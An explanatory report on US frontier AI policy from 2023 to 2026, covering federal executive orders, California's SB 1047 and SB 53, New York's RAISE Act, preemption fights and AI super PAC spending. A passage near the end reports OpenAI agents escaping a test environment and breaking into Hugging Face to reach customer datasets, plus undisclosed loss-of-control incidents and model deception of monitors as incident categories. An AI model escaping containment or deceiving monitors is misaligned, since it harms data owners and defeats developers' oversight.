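As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold can cover models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 if trends continued. The threshold can also miss dangerous models as better methods allow them to be trained with less computing power. Defenders, including the Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, accepted that the measure was imperfect but knew of no better one. California legislators copied the 10^26 figure into a state bill in 2024.

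Congress had never put the reporting duty into law, so it ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported on 7 May 2026 that he was considering an AI order of his own. Two weeks later, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described how Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied Trump not to sign it.

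On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" for national security review. The review is voluntary, and companies need no permission to release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

Biden's order shows what a Democratic president and his staff wanted. It is weak evidence of a Democratic party position, because hardly any elected Democrat had to commit to it. The claims also had support from both parties in Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley were one example. In another, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran worked with Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King on a framework that became a bill in December 2024. That bill dealt with weapons of mass destruction and left out loss of control. Senators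 could fit weapons into their existing work on terrorism and national security, but loss of control had no established place in Congress.

### The charge that donors captured AI policy

One criticism of Open Philanthropy in Politico's October 2023 article was that its donors had ties to the companies that Congress wanted to regulate. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

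Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller competitors. Both sides have a point, because the effect depends on the rule. A reporting rule that applies only above a $100 million threshold costs the largest companies a little and a start-up nothing. A licensing requirement could keep out a challenger that was about to catch up, and Anderljung and colleagues listed concentrated power and regulatory capture among the dangers of licensing. The charge is therefore stronger against the licensing proposals, which never became law, than against the order. The companies also disagreed about licensing, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed.

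Moskovitz said in 2023 that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer removes most of his personal financial motive, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, direct fellows to particular offices or pursue policy goals. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The count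 is good evidence against party bias, but it does not address the critics' complaint about which risks fellows would emphasise, because fellows could emphasise the same risks in either party's offices.

Donors had also paid for government staff before. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, indirectly paid the salaries of officials in Biden's science office.

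The other criticism was that talk of extinction crowded out harms that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once. He called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". There is little evidence that this focus crowded out other concerns. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a March 2023 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lists both him and Matheny as witnesses. Biden's order dealt with discrimination as well as frontier models, and the state AI committees ignored loss of control. In Congress, it was Republican leaders who had the civil rights sections cut from the 2024 privacy bill. Critics have a stronger case about money, though some people in AI safety dispute that their side was better funded.

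Political scientists have a less sinister explanation for this kind of coordination. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and solutions, and whom governments consult because the subject is technical. Bristow and colleagues describe the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as largely one such community. Its members wanted to prevent human extinction before donors offered them grants. People who read the same papers and comment on each other's drafts can arrive at the same threshold within three months without instructions from a donor. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, for example, both gave feedback on the white paper.

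Shared assumptions can also go unchallenged. Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that the field draws on a narrow group of highly educated, mostly white men, who may overlook harms they are unlikely to suffer. But they write that people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe support many of the same policies and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape control, and they reject the idea that the two groups are opposed camps.

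Conservatives revived the accusation about donors in 2026. Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. Its organisers had included a veteran of the Sunrise Movement, but it relaunched that spring as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), some Trump supporters suspected it was a front for effective altruists. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know who he was.

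### The Center for AI Policy and the funding of advocacy

Some people in AI safety make the opposite complaint, that donors funded research but left almost nobody to lobby for it. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) founded in June 2023, openly asked Congress for binding safety laws. Its draft law would have required private audits of the most advanced models and let a new government office block their release. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations, reporting 406 meetings with congressional offices, ten staff and costs of about $1.6 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET totalled about sixty times that annual cost. The centre closed later in 2025 for lack of money.

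By the centre's own count, US organisations working on AI governance employed about 200 researchers and 56 advocates. Green-Lowe argued that because of this imbalance, the movement had already missed an opportunity in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed but the movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network to support one. This is only partly true, since Alstott's licensing plan was already circulating in April and the White House had a threshold and a reporting duty ready by October. Research and private advice were enough to shape an order that a president could sign alone, but not to pass a law.

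The closure is weaker evidence of a general bias against advocacy than it seems. In 2024 several donors gave the centre six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and its main difficulty was finding staff. In 2025 it failed to win support from eight funders, including Open Philanthropy. Some said they had better options, some had lost faith in politics, and some had heard that the centre was not a good use of money. A former employee later wrote that it had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs. Other lobbying groups survived, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy had supported.

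The tax rules for donors also favour research over lobbying. A government-relations specialist who responded to Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that coverage of hidden influence, such as Politico's critical reporting, had also made it riskier for prominent donors to be seen supporting federal policy work. The specialist did not know whether this had affected the centre's funders. If it had, the coverage contributed to the closure of one of the few groups that lobbied openly.

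## State laws on frontier models in California and New York

In August 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force, California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that drew on a report by scholars he had appointed. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. By November 2026 Newsom was asking for several of the measures he had vetoed.

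### Who backed and opposed SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill the following February. California's legislative records name the outside groups that sponsor a bill, usually by proposing it or helping to write it. Public records seldom show that kind of help with bills in Congress.

SB 1047's three sponsors had different histories. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that released the 2023 extinction statement. Encode, a youth organisation, began in 2020 as a campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. Economic Security Project Action is the campaigning arm of a group that Chris Hughes co-founded and that had funded anti-monopoly work. Its aims fit the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster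 for researchers and start-ups. Groups with separate concerns about extinction, biased algorithms and corporate power thus backed the same bill, only months after critics had warned that concern about extinction would crowd out the other two.

Among scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. Li argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that a shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify and which many university researchers use. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) partly met the second objection, because the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. The first objection still applied, because developers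 had to take reasonable care over copies that others had lightly modified.

Opposition from Congress came largely from Democrats. In August 2024 eight California members of the House, led by Zoe Lofgren and including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that methods of testing for the dangers the bill addressed were immature and that companies would have to meet standards nobody had written yet. She also said the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

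Several of these members represented Silicon Valley, and Lofgren had opposed the antitrust bills aimed at some of the same companies. Even so, their argument about testing was reasonable in 2024. The bill addressed it by requiring "reasonable care". Courts routinely apply that standard where no technical rule exists, but it leaves a company unsure whether it has complied until someone sues.

### The three texts compared

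The RAISE column in this table gives the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Link to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs; some fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As SB 53 | Threshold suggested in the 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* |
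| Harm | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes by a barely supervised model; comparable harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or a model evading control | Close to SB 53 | Types of danger, but not the figures |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Voluntary policies of 2023 |
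| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | Related to the white paper's licensing option |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None | None | Work on loss of control |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers disclose any outside testing | None | White paper; Newsom's expert group |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Newsom's expert group |
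| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No provision | Newsom's expert group |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The computing threshold has the clearest research origin, and SB 1047's $100 million test also matches the white paper's estimate of the cost of reaching that threshold. The published safety plans have a more mixed origin. In 2023, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the idea that a company should commit in advance to stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and other leading companies adopted similar policies. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes Wiener calling SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" to write such commitments into law.

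The casualty and damage figures look like political choices. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people and counted serious injuries as well as deaths, and no new finding about AI explains the change.

All three texts left enforcement to state officials, and none gave victims a new right to sue for a catastrophe. The fines differed far more than the definitions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 1047 tied fines to the cost of the computing power used for training. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million, which equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to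 face the full set of duties.

### Newsom's expert group and SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection supports a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold and exempts small companies from most of its duties. The focus on large models therefore can't have been his main objection. SB 53 changed the duties, which fits better with his other argument, reported by CalMatters, that SB 1047 would curtail innovation.

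When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he convened a group led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed the bill. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report set out principles for legislation but did not endorse a bill or recommend a shutdown requirement.

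| The group's recommendation | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| More openness about safety practices and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with risk assessments for each new model |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part; no required evaluation and no new legal protection |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against covered employees; large developers must provide an anonymous channel |
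| Reporting of harmful incidents | Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| No definition of covered companies by computation alone | Adds a revenue test, but no model below 10^26 operations is covered |

According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, the group accepted a computing threshold as an "initial filter" but wanted regulators to also consider risk evaluations and effects on society. SB 53 has no comparable second stage. The law also falls short of the recommendation on outside evaluation, because legislators removed a clause on third-party audits shortly before the final vote.

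The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions the group or its report twice in its opening findings. The dates suggest that the report did influence the bill. When Wiener introduced the bill early in 2025, it dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. He added the provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports in July, about three weeks after the final report came out.

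However, the scholars mostly selected from provisions already in SB 1047. That bill had included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, mostly in stricter form. The scholars endorsed these in their report and passed over the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The report also gave Newsom a reason, other than pressure from companies, for signing one bill after rejecting the other. He had commissioned it after making up his mind about SB 1047.

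A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also been part of the earlier campaign, so the coalition largely stayed together after that campaign failed.

### New York's RAISE Act

In March 2025, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it that June, before California enacted SB 53. The passed version resembled California's SB 1047 in important ways. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bores, a former software engineer, later ran for Congress against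 opposition funded by AI companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite much of it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced much of the text with language from California's law and removed the release ban. They also set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts.

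The objection that the release ban was too vague was fair, since "unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure, but it does not explain why the fines had to be cut by 90 percent.

Bores and Gounardes did keep a 72-hour deadline for developers to report incidents and a new office in New York's financial regulator, both of which California lacked. The office can write detailed rules, and large developers pay for its work. A future head could make the law stricter without the legislature's approval, but one friendly to the industry could leave that power largely unused.

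Illinois joined California and New York in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. These laws are good evidence that Democrats who controlled state policy would accept disclosure rules for frontier models. They were not ready to accept much more in 2024 and 2025, and the party's best-known Californians in Congress had opposed the one bill that went further.

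### What the compromise gained and lost

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records 59 Assembly votes for SB 53, including at least two from Republicans. SB 1047 had received 48. California elected a new Assembly between the two votes, so differences in the bills' content may not explain the whole increase.

The clearer gain in support was outside the legislature, among AI companies. In 2024 Anthropic persuaded Wiener to narrow the state's power under SB 1047 to sue before any harm occurred, but still said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047 but spoke well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it. They had little to lose, because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the law's findings. The law makes it harder for them to stop and also covers competitors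 that had published less.

Companies also prefer one set of rules to several, and New York saved them a second set of calculations by copying California's definitions. Some developers wanted a federal law that would override the state laws altogether.

In return, safety advocates gave up a requirement that developers prevent harm. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, according to the California Assembly analysis. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, so a company that promises less has less risk of a fine. The Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

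The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored the first bill, called SB 53 its "weaker sequel" in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, because nobody inspects the companies. *Trust but Verify* describes the law more favorably, as a first step that produces evidence for later rules, at a time when acting early might entrench bad policy and acting late might leave people exposed.

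That assessment comes from people close to the law. Singer helped write the 2025 expert report, which Cuéllar co-led. By the time the Carnegie report appeared in November 2026, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, two other contributors had moved to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and another had moved to the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Their case for gathering evidence first is still sensible, but it depends on the law making companies report the incidents that matter.

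In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they reached five customer datasets. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in with no reported injuries therefore fits the definition poorly. A September 2025 California Assembly analysis shows that legislators had deliberately limited some categories to incidents that caused harm.

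SB 1047's broader definition covered any event in which a model, acting without a user's request, demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* confirms that developers would have had 72 hours to report such an event. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but it would have had to make that argument to the attorney general.

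California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack that November under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public did not know about most of the incidents in the first year of a transparency law, and OpenAI may not have broken that law. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

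### The September 2026 order and the return of the shutdown switch

On 18 September 2026 Newsom, by then a likely presidential candidate, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). His office advertised it as advancing an AI "kill switch", but no California law required one, so there was nothing of that kind to speed up. The order accelerated two laws that he had signed earlier that month, which *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), his office's announcement, identifies:

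- SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety. The order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedure.
- AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. The order sets a deadline of 1 December 2027.

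SB 813 also grew out of an academic proposal. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to choose among them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification, sponsored the bill, according to another California Assembly analysis. The order also asked officials whether the state should require large developers to accept outside verifiers in their laboratories, which implies that SB 813 had not done so.

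The rest of the order asked for recommendations by 16 November on verified safety reports, a shutdown switch and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, observed that some of these measures came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, and attributed the change to public alarm after attacks by AI agents. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows. Newsom again appointed scholars to advise him: Hadfield, Rob Reich of Stanford, and Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office. He also appointed Jason Goldman, a former technology executive.

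Their advice, released on 18 November, went beyond SB 1047 in places. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory state standards, outside testing both during training and before release, and power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 had only required developers to be able to shut models down themselves. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

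Outside testing will work only if testers are free to report bad results. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The experts therefore suggested that officials consider assigning auditors themselves. Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation on the company's behalf.

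Safety advocates were far more enthusiastic about the report than they had been about SB 53. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, calls the report "excellent", and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urges legislators to act on it at once. Newsom's office collected these reactions, so they are little evidence of how critics would respond.

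On 1 December Newsom announced that he would issue another order the following week, so that agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker had separately proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, but Newsom did not say whether it was among the four. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

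## Federal preemption and the AI super PACs of 2026

Congress can override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, either by passing a law that conflicts with them or by barring states from regulating the subject at all. AI companies have long asked for such a federal law, which might be simpler to follow than the state laws but also weaker. Their campaign for preemption united groups that had spent years arguing about which AI risks mattered. Preemption also became one of the main disputes behind a new kind of election spending.

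### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, so that it would fit the Senate's rules for simple-majority budget bills. The groups that opposed it stood to lose different things:

| Group | State laws at risk, passed or proposed |
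|---|---|
| Child-safety organisations | Limits on companion chatbots and on AI-generated sexual images of children |
| Unions | Rules on automated management and on digital copies of performers |
| Civil rights organisations | Laws against biased hiring and lending tools, such as Colorado's |
| State attorneys general, governors and legislators | Their own power to make and enforce AI law |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | New York's RAISE Act and the bill that became California's SB 53 |

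These groups could oppose the moratorium together without agreeing about AI. Each could defend the laws it cared about without making concessions to the others. An alliance in favour of a bill would have had to agree on definitions, thresholds and penalties, and a union might well have asked why it should use its influence to support rules for frontier models.

Some Republicans also opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which had recently protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, abandoned the deal and then proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

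Preemption was less unpopular than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium because the compromise had collapsed and he had nothing left to gain by defending it. Democrats had opposed it from the start, so their votes are better evidence of a party position. But the moratorium was easy to reject because it offered no federal rules in exchange for the state laws.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws risked losing broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, an exemption that might have drawn child-safety groups out of the alliance. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive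 order, so the laws stayed in force, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

### The Great American AI Act

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, in *The Flood*, the draft would have overridden many state laws on AI development but, as a concession to the states' defenders, would also have turned the most ambitious state rules for frontier models into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models.

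Several AI safety groups rejected the draft outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the best known, ran advertisements against Trahan. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

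Leicht thinks the group and its allies bet that they would get a better deal later, as more states passed laws and voters paid more attention to AI. He thinks they also bet on the alliance that had beaten the moratorium, which he describes as almost impossibly broad, stretching from the Democratic establishment to populists on the right. He doubts that its child-safety groups and unions would ever have traded state laws for rules on frontier models. He calls neither bet unreasonable, but he objects that the campaign may have scared off cosponsors and that it taught other legislators to expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it" if they made an unorthodox safety proposal.

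Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. Safety advocates' refusal of the deal is also easier to defend than he allows. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued since 2025 that rules like California's would be too weak as a federal standard. Although the draft seems to have improved enforcement, a Congress that overrides state laws may take many years to update its own. Accepting the deal would also have meant abandoning allies whose help safety advocates needed in 2025 and may need again. Leicht is more persuasive about the effect on legislators. Trahan was a Democrat trying to put binding safety rules into federal law, and a safety group ran advertisements against her.

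### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs and nonprofits spent most of the money in the 2026 fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter regulation, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Most of the details below come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) and Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*.

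| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, to the network's nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers |
| Aims | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Binding rules for the leading AI companies, with support from both parties |
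| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant; Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Chuck Schumer | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties |

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spends very large sums attacking a few opponents and rewards allies in both parties. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Build American AI sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, a method progressive groups had used to extract commitments from Democrats in 2019. Meta separately put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills and another $65 million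 into two PACs, one for each party.

By spring 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, counts only $27.9 million in recorded direct election spending from the industry's side by 6 November, against $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. Leading the Future kept some of the remaining money, and some may have been spent in ways that are hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

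Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had doubled the total by the election. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as support for a group that backs candidates. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of campaign filings, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections.

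A gift with such a condition can still free up other money for elections. A nonprofit with $10 million in unrestricted money might plan to spend half of it on policy work. If it then receives a restricted gift of $20 million, it can use the gift for that work and spend the whole $10 million on elections. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much unrestricted money it had.

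Campaign finance reformers saw little difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both networks' donors together and finds that they gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. But the networks wanted opposite things from Congress, and Public First was asking for rules that would apply to its own largest donor. Leading the Future's supporters replied that regulation protects established companies, including Anthropic. Critics had made the same charge against Open Philanthropy in 2023.

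### The campaign for and against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan district where the Democratic nominee is almost sure to win. Think Big's first advertisements against him, in late 2025, cost $118,350. Soon after they began, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening the RAISE Act. The timing suggests that the advertisements put pressure on her, but they were about Bores's campaign, and she had other reasons to listen to technology companies.

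Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42 percent, was for or against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports somewhat higher spending on Bores, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. By Stan's figures, Public First outspent Leading the Future on Bores by almost two to one.

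Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future could say that it had beaten a candidate who wrote an AI safety law, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was always likely to elect a Democrat who wanted regulation. Leicht says that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start and that "no one has a very compelling story to tell about what happened".

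After June the networks became more cautious. They had spent $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending for the whole cycle went to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs, which made the industry's support a liability. He suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the PACs were backing candidates in safe seats to gain a few allies in Congress, because a handful of members can sometimes stop regulation.

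That strategy would suit a company that wants Congress to do nothing better than it suits Leading the Future, because inaction leaves the state laws in place. To get preemption, the network needs a majority in the House, probably 60 votes in the Senate, and many Democrats.

### November's results and the claims about them

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. By Gage's count, Leading the Future picked three competitive general-election races and lost all three. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in the press. Its House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in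 North Carolina also lost. Most of its winning candidates ran in safe seats.

Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, all won. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Both networks claimed to be strong. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said "We showed our might." Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left, said that it was planning across several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

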